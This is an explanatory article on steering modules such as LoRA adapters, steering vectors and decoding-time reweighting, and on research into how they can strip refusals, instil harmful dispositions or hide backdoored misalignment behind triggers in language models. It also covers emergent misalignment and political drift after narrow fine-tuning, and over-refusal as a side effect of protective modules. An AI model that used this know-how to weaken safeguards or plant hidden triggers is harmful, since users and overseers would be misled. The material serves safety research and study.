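# Cheap steering modules and their use to push AI models toward harmful values

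## What steering modules are and what they can change

A steering module is a small add-on that changes how a large language model behaves while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Developers build these modules to make a general-purpose model write like a clinician, answer in simpler words, or better resist attempts to trick it. The same methods can also make a model express extremist views, deceive its users, or help people cause harm. The three main types are adapters, which act on a model's weights; steering vectors, which act on its internal activations; and decoding-time modules, which act on its choice of words.

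### Inside a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. There are usually billions of them, and most are stored in large tables called matrices. The model turns each token of the text it receives into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers that multiply them by weight matrices. The intermediate lists are called activations. The weights stay the same in every conversation, while the activations change with every token. After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

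Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, supplies broad knowledge but, as *IDEEA* (2026) notes, no guidance on how to behave, which comes from later training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on good sample answers, then train a second "reward" model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for changing too much from where it started. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably.

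Further training can greatly change a pre-trained model's behaviour. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave hateful statements to two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to continue. The version with only pre-training produced toxic text 67.4 percent of the time, and the chat version produced none. But the chat version is the same pre-trained model with further training, so it started with everything the model had learned in pre-training. That is one reason to expect that a further small change could bring the old behaviour back.

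Who can make such a change depends on access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Any model can also be frozen, meaning that its own parameters stay fixed while something added to it changes what it does.

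*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's weights to a landscape and each answer to a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a written instruction changes where the path begins, and an intervention on the activations pushes the path sideways along the way.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model's weight matrices. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. For a weight matrix $W$ the formula is

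$W' = W + BA$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. Training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. When a list of activations $x$ arrives, the model computes $Wx$ as before, computes $BAx$ alongside it, and adds the two results.

The adapter is small because $B$ and $A$ share a narrow dimension, called the rank. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 4,096 × 8 numbers in $B$ and 8 × 4,096 in $A$, or 65,536 in total, about 0.4 percent as many. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W$, so the adapter can change every entry of $W$. It can't change them independently, because each row of $BA$ is a weighted sum of the same eight rows of $A$.

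The share is even smaller across a whole model, because most adapters modify only some of its matrices. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, put rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each attention layer of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They trained 3,407,872 parameters, about 0.05% of the model's roughly seven billion.

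Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a new task requires changes in only a few directions. They found that on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. In one configuration, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would then take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

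Adapters have two other properties that matter for safety. An operator can swap them on a running model by subtracting one $BA$ from $W$ and adding another. Anyone can also add $BA$ into $W$ permanently and distribute the result. The merged matrix has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed, so the download looks like an ordinary model with no separate adapter file.

### Steering vectors

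A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's activations while the model runs:

$h' = h + mv$

Here $h$ is the activation at some point in the network, $v$ is the vector and $m$ is its strength. If the model's activations are 4,096 numbers long, so is $v$, which makes it a sixteenth of the size of the adapter calculated above.

Researchers usually find $v$ by contrasting examples. To get a vector for formality, for instance, they run the model on formal and casual text, average the activations for each, and subtract the casual average from the formal one. This needs no training. It assumes that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving along a direction gives more of the concept. Ostermann and colleagues grant that this assumption may fail for some concepts, layers or models, and claim only that it holds well enough, often enough,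 for steering to work. The studies they review used steering to change tone, truthfulness, sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear), the language of the answer, and whether a model declines a request.

Steering vectors can also be combined. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) added several at once, each with its own strength, and used a handful of examples per task to search for a good mixture. The average improvement across nine reasoning and safety tasks and three models was 8.2 percent.

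An operator can raise the strength $m$, lower it, or set it to zero in the middle of a conversation, and a negative value steers the model in the opposite direction. An operator can adjust an adapter in the same way if it is kept separate from the weights, by multiplying $BA$ by a number before adding it.

Steering modules can remain effective in long conversations where written instructions fail. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) protected a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, either with written safety instructions or with adapters and steering vectors trained on examples of ethical conduct. They then placed increasing amounts of text from old books between the instructions and an attempted jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The instructions worked about as well as the modules when there was little text in between, but with a lot of text they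 did worse than no instructions at all. The modules remained effective because they act on every token. A module that weakens safeguards should persist for the same reason.

### Decoding-time modules

A decoding-time module is a second model or a scorer that changes or selects the output as the main model generates it, without altering that model's weights or activations.

One version reweights each token. If the frozen model gives a token probability $p$, and a scorer gives the text so far, with that token attached, a reward $r$, the new probability is proportional to

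$p \cdot e^{wr}$

where $w$ sets how much the scorer counts. Suppose two words are in the running, at 80 and 20 percent, and the weighted reward $wr$ is higher by 2 for the less likely word. Its share gets multiplied by about 7.4 relative to the other, and it becomes the favourite at roughly 65 percent.

A cruder version, best-of-N, lets the frozen model write several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It can only pick from what the model already produces. Chittepu and colleagues tested it with a score that subtracted a penalty for harmfulness from a reward for helpfulness. Best-of-N gave the best results of the decoding-time methods they tried and came close to fine-tuning. The same procedure would select hostile answers if the scorer rewarded them.

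Liu and colleagues built a third version, proxy-tuning, out of two small models, one tuned and one not. At each step they took the token scores of both, subtracted the untuned scores from the tuned ones, and added the difference to the scores of a large frozen model:

$s' = s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{untuned}}$

Using a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 closed 88 percent of the gap between the raw model and its official chat version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. Toxic continuations fell from 67.4 percent to zero.

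Proxy-tuning needs the large model's output scores but not its weights. In its basic form, it also needs a shared vocabulary. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, using only the five highest token probabilities at each step, and improved its answers about recent events. A closed model may therefore be steerable if its developer lets users see the scores.

### Ordinary uses

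Most uses of these tools are ordinary. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a Llama 2 model adapted to write medical notes by training less than 1 percent of its weights. Park and colleagues trained an adapter to give answers suited to schoolchildren. It raised the average child-friendliness rating, which another model scored, from 3.0 to 5.7 out of 10.

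Lowet and Kurzeja's modules are themselves a safety measure. In their strongest form, they made the model resist multi-turn jailbreaks about 30 percentage points more often. But the model also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in tests of over-caution, and did somewhat worse at coding and using software tools.

### Lost refusals, harmful dispositions and harmful capabilities

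Calling an altered model "unsafe" can mean at least three things. The model may have stopped refusing harmful requests. It may have acquired a harmful disposition, which is a standing tendency to express extremist views, deceive or favour harm, even when the user hasn't asked for it. Or it may have gained a harmful capability, which is knowledge or skill that would help someone do serious damage.

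There is good evidence that a model can stop refusing harmful requests without developing harmful dispositions, and can develop those dispositions while still refusing. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time on a chosen set of questions, where the original model gave none. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Models trained this way typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly hostile.

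Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests can also make it more bigoted or immoral, but only in some models. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used steering to make three small models answer harmful requests and then checked what else had changed. Llama-3.1-8B got much worse on tests of prejudice and everyday morality, while Qwen-2.5-7B's scores on both barely changed.

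The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of declining. It detects lost refusals but can miss a harmful disposition altogether. A model like the one Betley and colleagues studied could have a low attack success rate and still give malicious advice to someone asking an innocent question.

Changing a model's capabilities looks much harder than changing its manners and apparent values. When Liu and colleagues used a small model specialised in code to steer a larger general one, the larger model's score on a programming test rose from 33.7 to 65.7 percent, but the small model scored 68.9 percent on its own, so the skill seems to have come from the module. On arithmetic problems, the combination scored 53.9 percent and the small specialist 40.6, so the frozen model was contributing something. If dangerous knowledge works similarly,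 which these experiments did not test, a module can draw out what the frozen model already knows or add what the module's maker was able to teach it, but a few megabytes will not turn a weak model into an expert in weapons.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice on AI has developers examine both a model's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, as sources of risk.

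### Three routes to harm

The obvious route is deliberate misuse, in which someone takes an open-weight model, builds or downloads a module that weakens its safeguards or gives it a harmful disposition, and uses the result. Often the aim is only to stop the model from refusing requests, and the maker may share the resulting safeguard-stripped model with others. Some people use these models without meaning harm. Lowet and Kurzeja, for example, used one to play the attacker in their own safety tests.

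Steering modules can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it. For comparison with their protective modules, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second set on text about doing careful work, which they had made in the same way but kept free of any content about values. They expected these modules to have little effect on safety, but the modules made the model easier to jailbreak at every conversation length they tried. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop making things up, Gemma-2-2B shifted left politically and Llama-3.1-8B shifted right. In one configuration meant to limit side effects, Llama also became partly jailbroken and far more openly prejudiced. A company that tests a customised model only on its intended task would miss these changes.

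Someone who uses a tainted module can cause harm without intending to. People routinely share adapters, and *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that hundreds of thousands had already been made for language models and image generators by 2023. An adapter that does its advertised job well can also carry a harmful disposition, and its maker can hide that disposition behind a backdoor, so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce this pattern, with a model that behaved in a misaligned way only when the user's message contained the trigger. Someone who tests such a model without happening on the trigger will see nothing wrong.

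## Why a module that strengthens a value can also weaken it: the theory

The strength $m$ in $h' = h + mv$ can be negative, so the same steering vector $v$ can make a model more careful or less careful. A similar argument applies to a model's output probabilities, with simpler arithmetic. A separate hypothesis about safety training would explain why even a small change can undo it. The mathematics is the same for any trait, so formal and casual wording can serve as an example.

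### One direction, two signs

Suppose a researcher can measure how formal a model's next words will be by taking a weighted sum of its activations. If the weights are $u$, the formality score is $u \cdot h$, and after steering it becomes

$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h + m\,(u \cdot v)$

If $u \cdot v$ is 0.5, a strength of 4 raises the score by 2 and a strength of −4 lowers it by 2, so casual wording doesn't require a second vector.

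This is exact only because the score is a weighted sum. In a real model, the activations pass through more layers after the software adds the vector, and those layers bend the straight line. A better approximation to the change in formality is

$am + bm^2$

Only the first term changes sign with $m$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, strengths of 1 and −1 change formality by 1.1 and −0.9, which are nearly opposite. Strengths of 10 and −10 change it by 20 and 0, so the vector has a large effect in one direction and none in the other. The sign argument therefore holds approximately for small pushes and becomes less accurate as they grow. The same is true of an adapter multiplied by a negative number.

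### Training as reweighting

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on a known result about the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for straying from the starting model. For an answer $y$ to a given prompt, it is

$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{start}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal tuned model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on that answer's reward. Decoding-time reweighting applies the same formula one token at a time, so a scorer attached to a frozen model can approximate the effect of training.

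Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer formally or casually, $\beta$ is 1, and the formal answer's reward is higher by ln 4, about 1.39. Tuning moves the odds of a formal answer from 1:1 to 4:1, so the tuned model answers formally 80 percent of the time. Flipping the sign of the reward makes the odds 1:4, or 20 percent formal. With the original reward, either doubling the gap or halving $\beta$ makes the odds 16:1, or 94 percent formal.

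The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives

$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$

and the last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two answers. Someone who has both models can see that the formal answer went from 50 to 80 percent and the casual one from 50 to 20. The difference between ln(0.8/0.5) and ln(0.2/0.5) is ln 4, which is the reward gap. In this sense the difference between a model before and after preference training is a record of what the training rewarded. The score difference that Liu and colleagues added to a large model in proxy-tuning is a token-by-token version of this record, and researchers have measured attacks that exploit such differences.

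Removing the reward returns the model to its starting behavior of answering formally half the time. Getting down to 20 percent requires reversing the reward. Removing a model's safety training likewise returns it to answering harmful requests the way the starting model would, but doesn't give it a new preference for harm.

Reweighting also can't produce answers that have zero probability under the starting model, and it can leave rare ones rare. If only 1 percent of the starting model's answers were formal, a gap of ln 4 would raise that share to about 4 percent.

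In practice, preference training rewards many things at once, so it changes more than a model's values. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, listed the tokens that a pre-trained Llama model favoured more than its safety-trained counterpart did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were openly harmful. Reversing the whole difference between those models would therefore reverse a good deal of writing style along with any values.

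Someone can also make a model less safe without reversing a sign. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) lets the user supply any reward and choose how much weight it has while the model writes. On a set of harmful questions, 43 percent of the model's replies were harmless with no reward, 100 percent with a reward for harmlessness, and 20 percent with a reward for helpfulness alone. Helpfulness is a good value, but on a harmful question it conflicts with refusing.

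### Safety in the first few words

The sign of a push doesn't explain why a small push can undo safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared the pre-trained and chat versions of two small models of that period, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on harmful replies that another model had written. At each token, they measured how much the two versions' predicted probabilities differed, using a standard measure called KL divergence. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Partway through a harmful reply, the chat models predicted the next token much as the pre-trained ones did.

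The Llama chat model opened with one of two stock refusal phrases in 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues then made the pre-trained models begin their replies with a refusal. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. Text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and models learn this pattern from pre-training alone. When replies instead started with harmful text, the chat models went from almost never continuing harmfully to doing so more than half the time as the opening got longer.

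For formality, the equivalent would be a model that had only learned to start letters with "Dear Sir or Madam". The rest of each letter would be formal because letters that start this way usually continue formally, so a module that changed the greeting could change the whole letter. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples shifts the first few tokens the most, which is consistent with this explanation.

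They attribute the pattern to a lack of training examples in which a model begins to help with something harmful and then stops. People who write sample answers rarely write one like this, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves this formally. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Training adjusts the model at position $t$ only to the extent that different choices of token there would change $H_t$. If the first $k$ tokens settle whether the reply is harmful, later tokens can't change the expected harm, so the training signal at their positions is exactly zero and better optimisation doesn't help. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. As a remedy, Young derives an extra penalty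 for failing to recover after a bad start, which creates a training signal at every position.

The mathematical argument holds only if the opening of a reply determines whether the reply is harmful. A reply can decline and then help anyway, or start innocently and turn dangerous in its third paragraph, and in those cases the training signal does reach later tokens. Bach and colleagues propose a more gradual effect, in which the signal weakens along the reply without disappearing. On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured a divergence of about 1.8 near the start of replies to harmful requests and about 0.5 later.

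Young's conclusion that standard training objectives cannot make safety deep looks too strong. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) kept Rafailov and colleagues' method but trained the model in stages. Its average measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe replies rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100. Young says the proof covers Rafailov and colleagues' method. But that method lowers the probability of a rejected reply as a whole, including its late tokens, and this may be how some signal gets past the horizon.

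There is also evidence that a model's activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless well into a harmful reply, even when its choice of words no longer reflects the difference. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful replies and examined the activations there. The further into a reply the marker came, the more clearly the activations separated harmful text from harmless.

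Bach and colleagues used the later tokens in a defence. As a safety-trained model generated text, they lowered the scores of tokens that its pre-trained counterpart scored highly, which is close to doubling the gap in the formality example. This reduced the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful reply from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent. Most scores on ordinary tests changed by at most a point or two.

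Developers can therefore reduce the weakness, but they haven't eliminated it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow safety as a known feature of current models. The paper's defender model assesses a request before deciding, and training changed the model most around the decision rather than in the first few tokens.

### One setting for honest and dishonest answers

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) built an adapter to work in both directions, with a single setting that can be +1, −1 or off. Clark trained it on 800 pairs of unfinished passages that differed only in whether they described the speaker as honest or dishonest. Nobody marked answers as better or worse. The training rewarded the adapter for moving the model's activations in opposite directions at +1 and −1, with constraints that kept the text coherent and the effect ordered across the three settings.

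Clark tested each method on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, unlike anything in the training pairs, where honesty competes with other values such as loyalty. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with credit for answers that changed in the intended direction and deductions for changes in the wrong direction and for changes to unrelated answers. On Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, the adapter scored 31.2, carefully engineered instructions 13.0, a simple instruction to be honest or dishonest 4.5, and an ordinary steering vector zero.

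The adapter's effect transferred from toy sentences to moral choices, and its sign determined whether answers became more or less honest. But it changed 47 percent of the answers to control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 29.9 percent of the answers it was meant to change. In a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the setting controlled something broader than honesty. The honesty score was −0.2 at one setting, 0 with the adapter off and 0.6 at the other, and the score for correct arithmetic rose from −0.3 to 0.1 to 0.7 across the same settings.

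Clark also had to check after training which sign meant "honest", because it depended on the random starting point. Pushing against a model's learned behaviour often damaged the text sooner than pushing with it. When Clark replaced the specialised adapter with LoRA, the score in that comparison fell from 21.4 to 1.0. Even if a common adapter moves a model strongly one way, its negative may not do the opposite.

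### When reversal doesn't give the opposite

A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect from the start. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions inside models that line up well with text expressing a concept, but suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. A developer who chose a protective vector by how well it matched examples of the desired trait, without testing the steered model, could therefore weaken that trait.

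A model can also be easier to steer toward one end of a trait than the other. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and storm, starting from passages of Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. Across 4,480 continuations, steering calm prose toward storm was easy, and the reverse was harder. The steering strengths that controlled the prose best also made it less coherent.

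*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) reports the same trade-off in steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask particular kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Stronger steering produced more questions of the right kind, above 90 percent for four of the seven kinds, but fluency fell when the steering was too strong. For two kinds, it began to fall early. Fluency is a particular problem for steering vectors because adding a vector to the activations does not itself keep garbled sentences unlikely. Reweighting, by contrast, multiplies the starting model's own probabilities, so a garbled sentence stays unlikely unless its reward is very high.

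A value may also not be a single direction. Formality involves vocabulary, grammar, greetings and sentence length, and averaging over formal and casual examples blends them. Subtracting the blend might produce slang, clipped sentences or simply fewer long words. The problem is presumably worse for honesty, since a model can fail to be honest by lying, flattering or leaving things out. The sign argument covers movement along the chosen line, but it doesn't establish whether the far end of that line is a value anyone would recognise.

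### What calculation can settle in advance

Much of the effect of reweighting is predictable before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves an exact formula for the most reward that training can gain at a given penalty, and shows how to estimate it from the starting model alone. In the formality example, anyone who knows the even starting odds and the reward gap can calculate in advance that the average reward will rise from 0.69 to 1.11. Best-of-N selection comes close to the theoretical limit.

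These calculations assume that the reward measures what its designer wanted. Suppose 1 percent of the starting model's answers are nonsense stuffed with legal phrases, and the rest are split evenly between formal and casual. The scorer rates formal answers ln 4 above casual ones, but it wrongly rates the nonsense as extremely formal, ln 16 above casual answers. At normal strength, 75 percent of answers are properly formal and 6 percent are nonsense. At triple strength, 43 percent are properly formal and 56 percent are nonsense. The same paper proves more generally that results drift further from the ideal as errors in the reward grow and as the penalty for straying from the starting model shrinks. The step from 80 to 94 percent formal is therefore safe only if the scorer has no such errors.

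The effects of steering vectors are much harder to predict. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well a vector works and how far apart its positive and negative examples lie in activation space.

Side effects are even harder to predict. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes another in three models. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent. The usual check measures the angle between two vectors, which is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict opposite effects. It accounted for at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects.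 To find out what else a safety vector changes, a developer has to run the steered model and measure it.

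## Experiments that shift a model's values with small fine-tunes

Fine-tuning can also have side effects on subjects that the training data never mentions. Researchers look for them by training a model on one narrow topic and then asking it about others. In some experiments, training on respectable data shifted the model's political views, while in others, training on bad advice or bad code made the model harmful in general.

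### Political shifts from respectable data

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. Three sets used the same 200 economics questions, with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers in dry academic prose. Others covered taste in music, food safety, workplace policy, business finance and dietary supplements. Apart from one deliberately pseudoscientific set of food advice, the material was factually defensible, and it passed content moderation.

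They then asked each model about ten other political subjects, and a language model acting as judge scored each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning economics model moved right on all ten, by amounts ranging from 0.13 on cultural taste to 0.32 on criminal justice. The left-leaning model moved left on all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. Smaller shifts appeared on everyday matters such as holidays and food.

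The models' answers barely changed on questions about hobbies and games, which served as a negative control. The models were also asked which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose right 44.5 percent of the time, the right-leaning economics model 49 percent and the left-leaning one 36 percent, while choices between east and west stayed the same. Some of the shift may therefore be little more than word association.

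Two checks did not use a judge to score the answers. The first used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's answers were 0.047 closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on a similarity scale. Right-leaning economics training cut this gap to 0.008, and left-leaning economics training widened it to 0.072. Training on the conservative version of the music data moved it to −0.058, which means the answers were closer to those of Republicans. The second check used 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option. The right-leaning economics model picked the left-coded option 23 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the left-leaning model.

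Fine-tuning data can shift a model's politics even if it isn't about politics and its author has no political aim. Fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, with an emphasis on diversity and inclusion, moved the model left by 0.15 on average, nearly as far as the left-leaning economics data did. The usual check that a fine-tuned model still works would not reveal the shift. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6 percent on a standard set of school mathematics problems, and every retrained version scored within one point of that except the one trained on pseudoscientific food advice.

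Mixing in an equal amount of general-purpose training data reduced both models' shifts, but unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one kept a significant shift on only two of the ten subjects.

### Examples in the prompt instead of training

Fine-tuning might only bring out associations that a few examples in the prompt could bring out just as well. To test this, Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to continue in the same style and with the same values on every topic.

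On economics itself, the examples moved the model almost as much as fine-tuning did. The right-leaning examples moved it by 0.22, compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning. On the ten other subjects, right-leaning fine-tuning moved the model right by an average of 0.21, but the examples moved it by only 0.01. With the left-leaning data, fine-tuning moved it left by an average of 0.20 and the examples by 0.15, so the examples produced most of that effect without any training. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may be why a few examples were enough to move it left on other subjects but not right.

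Graham and colleagues suggest using few-shot prompting to preview a fine-tune's effects without the expense of training. This would have worked for the left-leaning data, but for the right-leaning data it would have missed nearly all the effects outside economics and predicted a shift in the wrong direction on criminal justice.

### What the extremity score measures

The most alarming results come from two sets of 85 prompts, one testing for hard-right views and the other for hard-left views. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, scoring them from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions, each requesting the model's view of a group or topic, and collected 20 answers to each. The last column gives the share of those answers that GPT-4.1 judged extreme.

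| Training data | Hard-right set | Hard-left set | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Music, conservative fan | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Music, progressive fan | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Music, classical connoisseur | 0.31 | 0.25 | 7% |
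| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |
| Food advice, pseudoscientific | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% |

If the score measured political conviction, the right-leaning economics model should not have scored higher on the hard-left set than on the hard-right one. Nor should the balanced model have tied with it on the hard-right set. (A repeat of the hard-right test with more samples did separate them, at 0.40 and 0.29, with the original model at 0.14.)

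Many of the prompts state an extreme claim as if everyone agreed with it, or ask the model to argue for one, so a model can score high just by going along with the prompt. The academic tone of the economics data seems to encourage this. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning answers in an ordinary chatbot tone, keeping the content the same, the model trained on them still scored 0.29 on the hard-right set but only 0.14 on the hard-left set, close to the original model's score.

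An earlier experiment shows how much fine-tuning can change a model's willingness to answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) gave models 105 political statements and let them decline to take a position. ChatGPT 3.5 declined 92.55 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 0.42 percent after training on openly liberal material, and 1.66 percent after training on conservative material. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA adapters, the rate fell from 55.02 percent to 3.54 percent after liberal training and 12.56 percent after conservative training. Because training in either direction removed most of the refusals, a score that rises whenever a model stops declining will rise in both cases.

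The open questions are better evidence of a disposition, because nothing in them invites an extreme reply. The balanced economics model gave no extreme answers to them, which suggests that its 0.28 came from compliance. Compliance is a less likely explanation for the right-leaning model, which gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time, though with only eight questions the margin of error runs from 7 to 48 percent. The voice mattered here too, since the chatbot-style version gave extreme answers only 2 percent of the time. The low figures for the left-leaning models are only limited reassurance, because the questions were about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, and a model that had come to excuse revolutionary violence would have had little occasion to say so.

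The writing style of the training data alone can also make a model less safe. One model was trained on food-safety answers that were accurate but written like a wellness magazine. On prompts where users described dangerous delusions or health plans, it scored 0.58 for pushing back, down from 0.74. But it also scored 0.27 higher for credulity on the hobby questions, where there is little to be credulous about, so the credulity scores probably reflect style as well as belief.

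### The same data in an adapter

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't reveal how it changes a model's weights, so the GPT-4.1 results don't show what an adapter would do. Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the training with LoRA on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Training sixteen adapters took about 1.3 hours on a single processor.

The judged shifts were much smaller. The left-leaning economics data moved Gemma left by 0.09, and the right-leaning data moved it right by 0.04. The balanced data moved it further right, by 0.06, so this measure is no evidence that the slant of the answers caused the rightward shift.

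The forced choices gave a clearer result. The original Gemma picked the left-coded option 38.6 percent of the time. That fell to 32.1 percent with the balanced economics adapter and 20.7 percent with the right-leaning one, and rose to 45.5 percent with the left-leaning one. The music data had the largest effect, lowering the rate to 12.2 percent with the conservative version and raising it to 53.6 percent with the progressive one. An adapter trained on a hundred short answers about songs can change which side a model picks on unrelated questions, even if its longer answers change less.

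### Emergent misalignment

The rate of emergent misalignment varies with the model and the training data. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 percent in GPT-4o trained on insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, but only 4.7 percent for an open-weight coding model with an adapter. Later researchers found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice induces misalignment more effectively than training on insecure code.

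Most of these studies use the same test. The model answers eight open questions unrelated to its training, each at least several dozen times. A judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge tends to mark gibberish as misaligned, so without the coherence threshold, a model that had merely become incoherent would look malicious.

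Very small adapters are enough. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, two researchers who sign as Ed and Anna report that a single rank-1 adapter can make Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight Chinese model, broadly misaligned. At rank 1, the matrix $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the adapter's contribution is

$BAx = (a \cdot x)\,b$

The adapter always adds the same vector $b$, and the text affects only how much of it is added, so the adapter is in effect a steering vector with variable strength. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter consists of 8,192 numbers.

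### A shared internal direction

Ed and Anna also looked for what the misaligned models have in common. They took a model with nine rank-1 adapters trained on bad medical advice and found a direction $v$ by contrasting its misaligned answers with its aligned ones. They then removed that direction from the activations while the model ran:

$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$

where $v$ has length one. The result has no component left along $v$. Before the removal, 11.25 percent of answers were misaligned. Removing a separate direction at each layer brought this to 0, and removing one direction throughout brought it to 1 percent. (Adding such a direction to an unaltered model has the reverse effect.)

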